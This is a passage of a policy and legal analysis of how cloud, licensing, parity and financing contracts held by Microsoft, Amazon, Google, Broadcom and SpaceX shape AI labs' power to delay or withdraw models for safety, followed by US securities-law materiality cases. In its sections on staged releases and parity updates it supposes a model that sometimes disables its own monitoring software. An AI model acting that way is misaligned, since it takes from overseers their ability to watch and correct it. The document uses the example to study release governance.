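| Expert panel | Verifies a declaration of AGI | Not mentioned |

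Willison concludes from the new revenue term that the AGI clause no longer applies, and Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analysis firm, agrees that the "until AGI" condition has gone. They are right that the payments no longer depend on AGI, and neither does exclusivity, but the research rights are less clear. An amendment ordinarily leaves the terms it does not change in force. Microsoft therefore probably still has those rights until 2030 or until the panel verifies AGI, in which case the panel still has a role, though a much smaller one.

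In July, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported that the companies had revised their partnership again. This was probably a late account of the April amendment, which also ended Microsoft's exclusive access. On the available evidence, the April terms still apply in December 2026, as do any October 2025 terms they left unchanged.

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that the company had reached AGI, according to Insider Monkey's *OpenAI Declares “AGI Era” With Astra Launch*, but his statement was not a contractual declaration. If the safety guardrails apply only after a formal finding that OpenAI has reached AGI, and the companies no longer have much reason to make that finding, the guardrails may never take effect. Outsiders cannot tell whether the guardrails already apply or whether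 the companies have replaced them.

The April amendment also added a requirement that OpenAI's products ship first on Azure "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". This wording seems to mean that OpenAI has to wait if Microsoft is able to support a product but needs another month. Microsoft's engineers might find a fault in that time, or the delay might only let Microsoft's own products catch up. The announcement does not define "first" or limit the wait.

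### What the companies have not published

OpenAI and Microsoft have announced the outline of their licence but not the parts that would decide a dispute over safety. The public has the 2019 definition of AGI but not the current one, and the February statement that the definition had not changed does not settle whether the reported $100 billion condition still applied. *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* noted in 2025 that the companies had not disclosed the panel's composition, which also left its criteria open. Who chooses the members matters because a panel chosen jointly by the two companies may be independent of either one alone but still depend on both.

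The word "appropriate" in the guardrails clause leaves even more open. The guardrails could require Microsoft to run OpenAI's safety tests, apply the same restrictions on use, or stop offering a model when OpenAI withdraws it. They could also be a general promise to act responsibly. The difference would matter if the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee halted a release. The committee has power over OpenAI, but nothing the companies have announced makes its decisions binding on Microsoft. Unless the guardrails require Microsoft to follow those decisions, it might sell a model that the committee has stopped OpenAI from selling.

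A reader would need only a few sentences from the contract for most of these points. OpenAI could publish whether its partner has to respect a halt without revealing prices, training methods or product plans.

### Parity clauses

A partner with a parity clause can affect a model's release even if it never holds the weights. FTC staff found exclusivity, preference or parity terms in the partnerships they studied, though the terms varied. They also found that more than one partnership restricted the lab from sharing certain benefits with other cloud companies.

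One cloud company told the FTC that its "core ask" was to receive models and updates at the same time as the lab's own customers. It also wanted equal features, support, regional availability, prices, marketing and pay for salespeople. Its contract may have given it less, but these requests show that a parity clause can cover much more than the launch date.

In at least one partnership, the lab effectively had to keep the models on its partner's cloud on par with those on its own API. According to FTC staff, this meant the lab could not release a new model itself before launching it on the partner's cloud, or attract customers to its own API with substantially better models. The staff withheld the names to protect confidential information, so the public does not know which lab accepted these terms.

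Anthropic's exhibits leave out its general cloud contracts, which would probably contain any clause entitling Amazon or Google to each new Claude model on the day Anthropic releases it. Outsiders therefore still do not know whether either company has that right.

### How parity affects a staged release

A parity clause lets a lab delay a model for everyone, because nobody then has better access than the partner. The clause matters when the lab wants to give some people access before others, which is a common way to release a model cautiously.

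Suppose the lab from the earlier example, whose new model sometimes switches off its monitoring software, wants to offer the model to 1 percent of its own users, watch what happens for two weeks and then expand access. If it must launch on the partner's cloud first, it has to wait until the partner is ready, and then the partner's business customers get the model too. Those customers may build it into their own products, where the lab can see less of how people use it. The lab could ask the partner to limit access to a similarly small group, but then the staged release would need the partner's agreement.

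The wording of a parity clause determines whether the lab can share a model with outside testers without also having to give the partner access. If the partner's right to equal access begins when a model becomes "generally available", the lab can give the model to a few security firms first. If the right begins when the lab makes a model "available to any third party", sharing it with those firms probably triggers the right. A lawyer might draft either phrase with only commercial customers in mind.

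Restricting a model can also cause a dispute. The lab might sell a version that refuses to help with hacking and reserve the full version for vetted defenders. A partner with a right to equal features could ask for the full version and offer to do its own vetting. The lab would have to trust the partner's checks, refuse and risk breaching the contract, or withhold the full version from the defenders too.

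A right to parity restricts withdrawing a model from the partner's cloud more than withdrawing it from the lab's own API. The lab can normally remove a model from its API and leave it on the partner's cloud, because the partner then has more than parity. But if the model is being misused on the partner's cloud, removing it only there would give the partner less than the lab's own customers get. To comply, the lab might have to withdraw the model everywhere, which would cost more and might make the lab hesitate.

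A partner's right to receive updates at the same time as the lab's own users is meant to prevent favouritism, but it can also delay safety improvements. If a model disables its monitoring and the lab trains a version that doesn't, this right could stop the lab from giving its own users the new version until the partner has installed it. The worse model would then stay in use for longer.

A short exemption could avoid most of these problems by excluding testing from the parity rule and letting the lab impose temporary restrictions for safety reasons, with notice to the partner. FTC staff describe no such exemption, but they were studying competition, so the contracts may contain one that they had no reason to mention. Whether a contract has this exemption matters more than whether it has a parity clause.

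### The joint Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI also set up a body that could slow releases. In its response to the British government before the 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described a joint Deployment Safety Board whose processes date from 2021. The companies had jointly defined capability thresholds, and a model that reached one would trigger a review before its first release or its later deployment in other products. Microsoft said the companies had used this process for several frontier models, including GPT-4.

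The best evidence that the joint board did more than approve whatever came before it concerns GPT-4. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model, but Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. This account comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. The joint board had not simply agreed to all three, though the summary does not specify whether it had rejected the other two or had yet to rule on them.

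The same account says that in 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which relays a New Yorker investigation of April 2026, adds that OpenAI reportedly advised against the test and that the users did not know about it. Microsoft at first denied the story to The New York Times in 2024, then confirmed that a small Bing test had used an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, treats the episode as confirmed.

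The test became an issue inside OpenAI because Altman did not tell the directors about it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists it among the warning signs that preceded Altman's dismissal in 2023. According to CryptoRank, former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell testified that the model posed no major risk but that companies need to set strong precedents and follow their safety processes reliably. Tasha McCauley, a director at the time, said Altman had wrongly claimed that OpenAI's lawyers considered a safety board review unnecessary for a later model, GPT-4 Turbo.

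The partner skipped the review in one case, and in the other the lab's chief executive reportedly gave a false reason for skipping it. Outsiders know about both cases mainly from journalists and testimony. If the companies had been required to report missed reviews, OpenAI's directors could have learned of the India test sooner, from a notice.

### Pressure to release, or a second key

In October 2015, while planning OpenAI and before Microsoft had invested in it, Altman proposed a safety board to Musk as the "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. A partner can provide this second approval if it has its own testers, its own reputation to protect and the power to refuse. Microsoft has some of these. It advertises its own content filtering for OpenAI models on Azure, so customers there may get a layer of protection that OpenAI did not build.

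Giving two companies control over a model's release is safer than giving it to one only if both must approve. Under a licence that lets each company release the model separately, the model reaches the public when the less cautious company decides to go ahead. The India test followed this pattern. OpenAI reportedly advised against it and the joint board had not approved it, but Microsoft was able to proceed.

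A right to receive models first or at the same time falls between the two. It can slow a release because the lab has to wait for the partner, but the wait depends on the partner's readiness, not on any finding about danger. A partner that competes with the lab might also welcome a delay. The current Microsoft–OpenAI terms combine a licence, a first-shipment right and possibly a joint review, so the same partner could speed up one release and hold back another.

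The documented cases suggest that these rights weaken a lab's control over release more often than they add a reliable check. This judgement rests on a few episodes, mostly from 2022 and 2023, and successful reviews get less coverage than missed ones. It would change if the companies showed that Microsoft must respect a halt by OpenAI, or that neither company can deploy a new model until the joint board has approved it.

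Neither the October 2025 nor the April 2026 announcement mentions the joint board. Since April, OpenAI has been able to sell its products through any cloud company, including Amazon, which had no part in setting up the board. Even if the board still meets, a model could now reach customers through a partner that never agreed to the board's reviews.

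## Compute contracts and financing conditions

A company that rents chips or lends money to a lab can make a safety decision expensive, even if it has no licence to the lab's models, no director and no vote. It does so through compute conditions, which are terms that tie computing capacity, or the money to pay for it, to spending, milestones, conduct or notice. Anthropic's compute conditions are the best documented. It filed its financing agreements with Google, Amazon and Broadcom as exhibits, with many of the figures redacted. Outsiders mostly rely on the summary in its prospectus for its cloud contracts and its agreements with SpaceX.

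### Payments that continue during a delay

A minimum spending commitment requires a customer to pay a set sum over the life of a contract, even if it uses less than expected. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists three such commitments from Anthropic's amended filing of November 2: at least $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by mid-2033. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, with some adjustments and exceptions.

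Anthropic can end any of the three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach, according to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026). It can also cancel any part of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft does not deliver. The reported grounds for paying less do not include holding back a dangerous model. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's computing contracts as non-cancelable and puts its total commitments, including leases, at $900.9 billion.

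These minimums matter to a safety decision because new models bring in the revenue that pays them. According to Zinner, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were roughly double its revenue in the first half of 2025 but only 55 percent of revenue a year later, because sales had grown faster than the cost of capacity it had already committed to buy. If revenue stalled, Anthropic would still have to pay for that capacity.

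### Funding tied to revenue and capacity

Under an agreement signed in March 2026, Google bought about $10 billion of nonvoting shares in Anthropic and promised further money, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. To get it, Anthropic has to satisfy conditions in certain compute agreements with third parties and reach revenue targets for the preceding twelve months. Google can defer the money tied to those targets if Anthropic misses them. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded them.

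Accounts of the amount differ. Zinner reads the prospectus as providing up to $20 billion, while Rijo puts the sum in the exhibits at $30 billion, as Nolan reported in the spring. The difference may come from Google's option to buy up to $10 billion of shares alongside the public offering, because any purchase would reduce the later financing by the same amount. Google did buy shares alongside the offering, so on Zinner's figures as little as $10 billion may remain.

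Amazon promised Anthropic up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion. Anthropic can draw each step once it reaches a milestone for computing capacity under the two companies' commercial agreements. A lab that postponed a release could lose revenue, and therefore Google's money, but could still collect from Amazon as long as it kept adding chips. It could lose Amazon's money, even with excellent sales, if it stopped expanding because it considered a larger model too dangerous to train.

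Broadcom, which makes chips that Google designs, set a vaguer condition. According to Particle News, Broadcom disclosed in April that Anthropic's access to about 3.5 gigawatts of extra capacity from 2027 depends on Anthropic's continued commercial performance. A supplier could argue that a lab with no new model to sell had not met this condition, and the lab would find that harder to disprove than a claim that it had missed a revenue target.

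### Broadcom's notes and the terms of default

Broadcom leases chips to Anthropic and also lends it part of the rent. An Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom a fee each quarter, and Anthropic can pay part of this fee by issuing notes to Broadcom, up to a total of $42 billion. Anthropic cannot use the notes for anything else. The agreement, as quoted by Rijo, specifies that "in no event shall any amount drawn on a Note be paid in cash".

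Notes carry 9 percent annual interest if issued in normal conditions and 13 percent if issued during a "Breach Period." Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter, so $10 billion of notes would accrue about $930 million in the first year at the lower rate and $1.36 billion at the higher one. The notes could cover about a third of a five-year, $125.2 billion chip lease, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*.

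At first this arrangement makes it easier to postpone a launch, because the lab can keep its chips through some months of weak revenue without spending all its cash. A default would make postponement harder. Anthropic warned investors that certain payment or performance defaults could make a large part of its lease obligations due at once and also limit its use of the notes to pay them. Lenders commonly waive a default in return for changes at the borrower, such as spending cuts or asset sales, and a lender could also ask for an earlier product launch. No one has reported such a request to Anthropic, but directors who want to avoid the risk of default have a reason to protect revenue.

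Anthropic has also put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more. It acknowledged in its prospectus that Broadcom's roles as supplier and financier create "potential conflicts of interest" that could affect Anthropic's access to computing.

Other lenders have since joined. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a new company that will borrow to buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom is supporting the chips' resale value, up to the amount of the loans that rank first for repayment. These lenders need not own Anthropic shares, but they have a direct interest in Anthropic paying its rent on time. The announcement does not give the lease's default terms.

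### SpaceX's ninety days' notice

Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are easier for both sides to end. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms that extend into 2029. It will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. Neither company can cancel during an initial period, which ends in January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. After that, either can leave on 90 days' notice. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that the first agreement could end as early as the beginning of April 2027 and the second as early as the end of May.

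A lab that wanted to pause could use the notice clause to shed a large cost, but SpaceX could also use it to take the chips away or raise the price. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that if computing became scarcer, SpaceX could cancel and offer the same capacity at two or three times the price, according to IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). At double the price, Anthropic would owe SpaceX $6.2 billion a month, more than its average monthly revenue of $5.7 billion in the third quarter. Musk replied that the clause also exposes SpaceX, which would earn less if computing became plentiful. Days later, asked about reports that Anthropic might stop renting after mid-2027, Musk said SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back but expected the opposite to happen, as 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026) reported.

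In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year commitments. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company naming this spending as a main cause of its loss. SpaceX probably supplied most of the capacity, since it earned about $5.03 billion that quarter from an unnamed customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. A lab therefore has to choose between cheaper long-term capacity that it can't stop paying for and more expensive short-term capacity that it can give up but may also lose.

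### Withdrawing chips because of a model's conduct

After SpaceX and Anthropic announced their compute deal in May 2026, Musk publicly wrote that SpaceX reserved the right "to reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) noted that the press release did not include this condition. It is also missing from the terms that Zinner and Cape Fear Advisors report from Anthropic's prospectus, so it may never have been part of the contract.

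SpaceX will hardly need the claimed right after early 2027, when it can cancel on 90 days' notice without proving harm or giving any reason. The right would matter during the non-cancelable periods, or if SpaceX wanted to act in less than 90 days. Willison calls the claim a new supply chain risk for Anthropic and presumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm. Musk runs a competing lab, so a rival would then be judging whether Claude was too dangerous to run.

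A right like this could still be useful. If a lab kept running a dangerous model because its board had failed to act, a supplier might be the only outsider able to stop it quickly. The right would be a better safeguard if an independent evaluator decided whether the model had caused harm.

Ordinary cloud terms can have a similar effect without mentioning AI. Amazon's standard customer agreement lets it suspend a customer whose use creates a security risk or could expose Amazon to liability. In January 2021 Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before suspending it over violent posts, and a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. Anthropic has probably negotiated stronger protection than Parler had. Published accounts of its contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft cover when Anthropic may leave, but not when those companies may suspend it.

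### What a six-month postponement would cost

Suppose a lab with Anthropic's contracts plans to release its main model on January 1, 2027, but delays it to July 1 for safety reasons. Anthropic may soon face such a decision. It warned in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress, which would trigger additional safety rules.

| Item | Amount over six months | Filed by Anthropic | Assumed here |
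|---|---|---|---|
| Google minimum | $8.3 billion | $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | Even spending over the term |
| Amazon minimum | $5.5 billion | $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | Even spending over the term |
| Microsoft minimum | $3.4 billion | $44.9 billion, November 2026 to mid-2033 | Even spending over the term |
| SpaceX fees | $18.6 billion | About $3.1 billion a month at full delivery | Full delivery by January; neither side cancels |
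| **Payments that continue** | **About $36 billion** | | |
| Revenue lost | $8.5 billion | Third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion | The new model would have raised revenue by 25 percent |
| Google funding at risk | $10 billion to $30 billion, deferred | Funding depends on revenue targets | The lab misses a target; range reflects the differing accounts |
| Amazon funding at risk | Up to $15 billion | Funding depends on capacity milestones | Lost only if the lab also slows its expansion |

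The lab would owe the $36 billion even if it released the model on time. The delay itself would cost $8.5 billion in lost sales, plus any funding that Google or Amazon withholds. Older models would still bring in about $34 billion at the third-quarter rate, slightly less than the continuing payments. The lab would therefore have to cover salaries and most other costs from its reserves.

The lab could reduce the bill by giving SpaceX notice as early as possible. That would save between $3.1 billion and $9.3 billion, depending on how the monthly fee is split between the two agreements, but it would lose the chips and might struggle to get them back.

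Assuming even payments over the length of the cloud contracts probably overstates what Anthropic would owe Google and Amazon in early 2027. Even payments would come to $6.9 billion a quarter for those two companies alone. Anthropic's whole compute and infrastructure bill for the third quarter of 2026 was $9.9 billion, and only $4.9 billion of that was for anything other than short-term compute. The actual payments must therefore start lower and rise later, so a postponement would cost more in 2028 than in early 2027. Rent on the $125.2 billion Broadcom lease would also raise the cost. Deliveries under that lease are due to begin in 2027, and the rent would average $12.5 billion every six months once all the chips are in place.

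Whether Google could defer its money depends on figures that Anthropic blacked out. Because the targets cover twelve months, a bad half-year affects them less than it would a quarterly target. If revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate until the new model arrived, the lab would take in $68 billion in the year to June 2027 with the postponement, 11 percent less than the $76 billion it would take in without it. A target based on 2026 sales would be easy to meet either way, but one that assumed rapid growth might not be.

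Anthropic could afford all this. At the end of September it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and $14.8 billion in unused credit, and it has since raised tens of billions more by going public. If its directors released a dangerous model on schedule in January 2027, they could not reasonably claim that these contracts had forced them to. A lab with less cash, or one facing a two-year delay, could make that claim more plausibly.

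Outsiders cannot do the same calculation for OpenAI. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of OpenAI computing contracts, including about $300 billion with Oracle, and finds no published cancellation terms for $688 billion of that. OpenAI may be able to cancel some of these contracts cheaply, or it may be bound to all of them.

### Whether competing suppliers weaken each other's leverage

A lab that buys from several suppliers should be able to resist pressure from any one. Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool from multiple strategic partners", and it runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*. Some suppliers also depend heavily on Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's average yearly commitment to each supplier with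 that supplier's revenue:

| Supplier | Anthropic's yearly commitment as a share of the supplier's revenue |
|---|---|
| SpaceX | 63 percent |
| Broadcom | 39 percent |
| Alphabet (Google) | 4.1 percent |
| Microsoft | 2.1 percent |
| Amazon | 1.5 percent |

On these figures, cutting Anthropic off would hurt SpaceX badly. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the two customers already provide more than half of SpaceX's income. But SpaceX told SEC staff in June that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because advanced computing was so scarce. It had a reason to play down its need for Anthropic, since it was arguing that it did not have to file the contracts. Still, if the shortage continues, SpaceX can probably find new customers faster than Anthropic can find $3.1 billion a month of chips elsewhere.

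Anthropic's near-term spending is also less diversified than its list of suppliers suggests. SpaceX accounts for just over half of the continuing payments in the six-month example. Its share of the computing is probably smaller, since short-term capacity costs more, but that capacity would still be hard to replace in 90 days. Moving work between chip types takes engineering effort, and a lab can't easily switch in the middle of a large training run. Anthropic also can't credibly threaten to move its Google spending to Amazon, because it owes both companies their minimums regardless.

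Amazon and Google have other reasons to be careful with Anthropic. Amazon valued its holdings in the company at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice what Anthropic has committed to spend with Amazon. Cutting off Anthropic's access to chips would damage that investment, so Amazon seems unlikely to threaten this openly. The investment also gives Amazon a strong interest in Anthropic's growth.

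Competition between suppliers therefore protects a lab best against a demand that only one of them makes, such as an unreasonable price or early access to a model. It protects a lab much less against pressure that they all create. Google's revenue targets, Broadcom's commercial-performance condition and the cloud companies' sales of Claude all reward a lab for selling more. These arrangements discourage a lab from postponing a model even if no supplier threatens it, and adding another supplier with similar terms would not help.

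### Funding conditions on OpenAI's governance

Some of OpenAI's investors made their funding conditional on changes to its corporate structure. Reuters reported that investors in its $6.6 billion round of October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not change its structure within two years. SoftBank later committed up to $40 billion in two payments. It paid the first $10 billion in April 2025. The second payment was to be up to $30 billion, but only $10 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October, and SoftBank paid the rest in December.

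The condition made it very expensive for OpenAI to keep its old structure, under which the nonprofit's control was stronger in some respects, but it did not determine the new structure. OpenAI stood to lose $20 billion if it missed the deadline, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California may have gained bargaining power. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that its safety committee could delay a release over safety concerns, and the agreements with the attorneys general later made that power binding. An investor's deadline can thus strengthen a regulator that can hold up the deal, but the public has no such power over a financing that needs no official's approval.

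Nvidia's plan to invest in OpenAI followed the same pattern as Amazon's funding of Anthropic. In a September 2025 letter of intent, Nvidia proposed to invest up to $100 billion in stages, as OpenAI installed each gigawatt of Nvidia systems. The companies did not carry out that plan as first announced, and Nvidia committed $30 billion in February 2026 instead.

Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI, announced the same month, provided $15 billion at the start, with another $35 billion to follow once OpenAI met conditions that the companies did not publish. The Information reported that these might include a public listing or the achievement of AGI. If so, OpenAI would have a financial incentive to take on public shareholders, whatever its directors thought of the timing, or to declare that it had built the kind of system its safety rules focus on most.

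Amazon had paid the full amount by the end of July 2026, although OpenAI had neither listed its shares nor formally declared AGI by then. The conditions may have been misreported, OpenAI's confidential filing in June may have satisfied them, or Amazon may have waived them. If Amazon waived them, it may have asked for something in return, but neither company has disclosed whether it did.

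## How securities law decides what is material

US securities law would generally require Amazon or OpenAI to disclose such a bargain only if it was material and some rule required the company to speak about it. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The Supreme Court developed this test in a series of cases, and the one that set the standard concerned omitted facts about an investor's influence.

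### The reasonable investor

In February 1969 National Industries bought 34 percent of the voting stock of TSC Industries from TSC's founder and his family. The founder and his son left the board, and five National nominees joined it. National's president became TSC's chairman, and another National executive became chairman of the board's executive committee. That October the board agreed to sell all of TSC's assets to National, with National's nominees abstaining.

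The two companies then sent shareholders a proxy statement, the document that informs a shareholder vote. It disclosed National's 34 percent stake and named its five nominees, who made up half the board. It left out the two chairmanships and the fact that both companies had told the SEC that National might count as TSC's parent.

A shareholder sued, and the appeals court ruled that the omissions were material because a reasonable shareholder "might" have thought them important. The U.S. Supreme Court set a stricter standard in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), requiring a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. In other words, the fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of available information, but it need not change anyone's vote. The justices feared that under a lower standard, managers worried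 about lawsuits would bury shareholders "in an avalanche of trivial information".

By that measure, the undisclosed chairmanships were not so obviously important that a court could skip a trial, since shareholders already knew about National's stake and nominees. But a footnote in *TSC* adds that hiding the stake and the nominees would have been misleading whether or not National controlled TSC, because they gave National at least some influence, and that alone would have mattered to shareholders.

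A lab therefore can't dismiss an investor's rights as immaterial just because they fall short of control. But the footnote may not apply broadly. National was the buyer in the sale that shareholders had to approve, so its influence bore directly on the price they would get. An investor's say over a model's release rarely creates so clear a conflict.

### Uncertain events and small numbers

Most control rights matter only if something else happens first. The U.S. Supreme Court considered when uncertain events are material in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, a manufacturer, had held merger talks with Combustion Engineering since 1976 and publicly denied them three times before accepting an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. The defendants argued that merger talks become material only once both sides agree on price and structure.

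In Basic v. Levinson, the Supreme Court rejected a rule that merger talks are immaterial until the parties agree on price and structure. It held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on the event's probability and magnitude. A merger can end a small company's existence, so talks can become material even while they are likely to fail. To judge the probability, a court can look at board resolutions, instructions to bankers and actual negotiations.

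The *Basic* opinion also separates materiality from secrecy. A company may have good reasons to keep talks confidential, but those reasons are relevant to whether it has a duty to disclose the talks, not to whether investors would consider them important. By the same logic, a confidentiality clause in an investment agreement is not evidence that the agreement is immaterial.

*Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011) concerned reports that some users of Zicam, a cold remedy, had lost their sense of smell. Matrixx argued that the reports could not be material because there were too few to be statistically significant. The Court unanimously disagreed, according to SCOTUSblog's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*. Doctors and regulators often act on weaker evidence, and the justices reasoned that investors sometimes would too. The Court instead adopted an inquiry into the "source, content,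 and context of the reports", as quoted in Faegre Baker Daniels' *Supreme Court Decides Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*. An AI lab with three alarming test results could not assume they were immaterial just because there were only three.

The SEC's staff took a similar view of accounting errors in Staff Accounting Bulletin 99, issued in August 1999. Many accountants treated a misstatement of less than 5 percent as immaterial. The bulletin allows that threshold as a first step but not as the only test. A small error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a missed forecast, conceals an unlawful transaction, raises managers' pay, or affects the company's compliance with regulations or loan terms. The bulletin is staff guidance and does not bind courts, but a federal appeals court found it persuasive in *Ganino v. Citizens Utilities* (2000), which concerned fees equal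 to about 1.7 percent of revenue.

The point about loan terms applies to the labs. A modest revenue shortfall could matter a great deal if it let Google defer billions of dollars or put a chip lease into default. Those conditions are probably material because of the amounts alone. It is harder to show that a right is material if an investor rarely uses it and little money moves when they do.

### A veto worth $60 million to one side and $2 billion to the other

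Suppose a lab is worth $500 billion and one investor can veto any safety postponement longer than a month. Suppose also that there is a 10 percent chance the lab will want a six-month postponement in the coming year, and a 20 percent chance the investor would then veto it. With these invented figures, the chance that the investor blocks a postponement that year is 2 percent.

Releasing the model on time adds $8 billion to the company's value, but it also carries a 5 percent chance of a disaster, such as criminals using the model to shut down power grids. The disaster would cost the company $100 billion in lost value, including any compensation it pays, and would do another $2 trillion of uncompensated harm to other people.

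| Result of the veto | Amount if it happens | Probability | Expected amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company gains by releasing on time | +$8 billion | 2 percent | +$160 million |
| Company loses value in a disaster | −$100 billion | 0.1 percent | −$100 million |
| **Net effect on the company** | | | **+$60 million** |
| **Uncompensated harm to outsiders** | −$2 trillion | 0.1 percent | **−$2 billion** |

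The veto raises the company's expected value by about a hundredth of one percent. Outsiders' expected loss is 33 times larger than the shareholders' gain. An investor who considered only the net effect on the company's value would have no reason to object to the veto and little reason to want to know about it.

The company's expected loss stays far below the outsiders' even under more pessimistic assumptions. If the investor always used its veto and every early release ended in disaster, the company's expected loss would be $9.2 billion, or 1.8 percent of its value, and the outsiders' expected loss would be $200 billion. Limited liability widens the gap further in the worst cases. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so if the uncompensated harm rose from $2 trillion to $20 trillion, the company's loss could rise only from $100 billion to $500 billion.

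The outsiders' loss does not itself count because of how *Basic* measures magnitude. The opinion adopts a formula from an earlier appeals court case that weighs an event "in light of the totality of the company activity". Under that formula, harm to strangers counts only if it affects the company through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. A pension fund that owns shares across the whole economy would bear some of the $2 trillion loss through its other holdings, but the formula does not clearly let a court count that either.

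The calculation shows only that a lab's lawyers could honestly advise that the veto is immaterial. A court could still disagree, because judges do not multiply probabilities and compare the answer with a cut-off. A jury could decide that a reasonable investor would want to know about a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a fifth of the company's value, or that the veto shows who is really in charge.

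Timing makes the problem worse. Once the directors have voted to postpone, the 10 percent chance becomes a certainty. The expected gain to the company rises to $600 million and the expected harm to outsiders to $20 billion. The veto would look most important to investors while its holder was deciding whether to use it, so outsiders would have little time to respond even if the company told them at once.

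### When a company has to speak

A company can lawfully keep some material facts secret. Macquarie Infrastructure owned terminals that stored heavy fuel oil containing about 3 percent sulphur. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency adopted a rule capping sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5 percent from 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for that oil was shrinking, and its shares fell about 41 percent.

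An investor sued under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, arguing that other SEC rules had obliged Macquarie to discuss the cap. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that this was not enough, because the relevant part of Rule 10b-5 covers lies and half-truths but not pure omissions. A half-truth is a true statement made misleading by what it leaves out. In the opinion's example, a child who ate a whole cake tells a half-truth by admitting to having had "dessert", but not by leaving the cake unmentioned.

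Despite the ruling, the SEC can still punish a company for leaving out information that SEC rules require. Investors can also sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 if a registration statement omits a required fact. A lab's liability for an omission therefore depends largely on what the filing rules require, which is a separate question from materiality.

Buyers who can trace their shares to Anthropic's registration statement can sue under Section 11. OpenAI has no public registration statement, so its investors can't, but Rule 10b-5 also covers its private share sales. *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975) limits private claims under Rule 10b-5 to people who bought or sold the securities, so someone who was harmed by a lab's model but never traded its securities has no claim under the rule, however misleading the lab's account of its governance.

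### A lab that advertises independent safety governance

Labs often describe their governance in statements of belief, which the law treats differently from statements of fact. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, wrote in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later sued the company over alleged kickbacks from drug makers. Pension funds that had bought shares argued that the statement about its contracts was false.

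In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a statement of opinion is false if the speaker did not believe it or if it contains a false factual claim, but not just because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can also mislead by omission, because readers may reasonably assume that the company made some inquiry first. One of the Court's examples, cited by JD Supra, is a company that declares its conduct lawful against its own lawyers' advice.

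Now take the lab with the investor veto, and suppose that it is selling shares and mentions the veto nowhere. The result depends heavily on its choice of words:

| What the lab tells investors | Probable treatment, if the veto is material |
|---|---|
| Nothing about safety governance | A pure omission, so no private claim under this part of Rule 10b-5 |
| "We take safety seriously" | Probably too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on |
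| "We believe our safety governance is independent" | Misleading if the lab knew of the veto and readers would assume there was none |
| "Our independent safety board can postpone any release" | A half-truth, because an investor can undo the board's decision |
| "Our independent safety board has the final say" | False |

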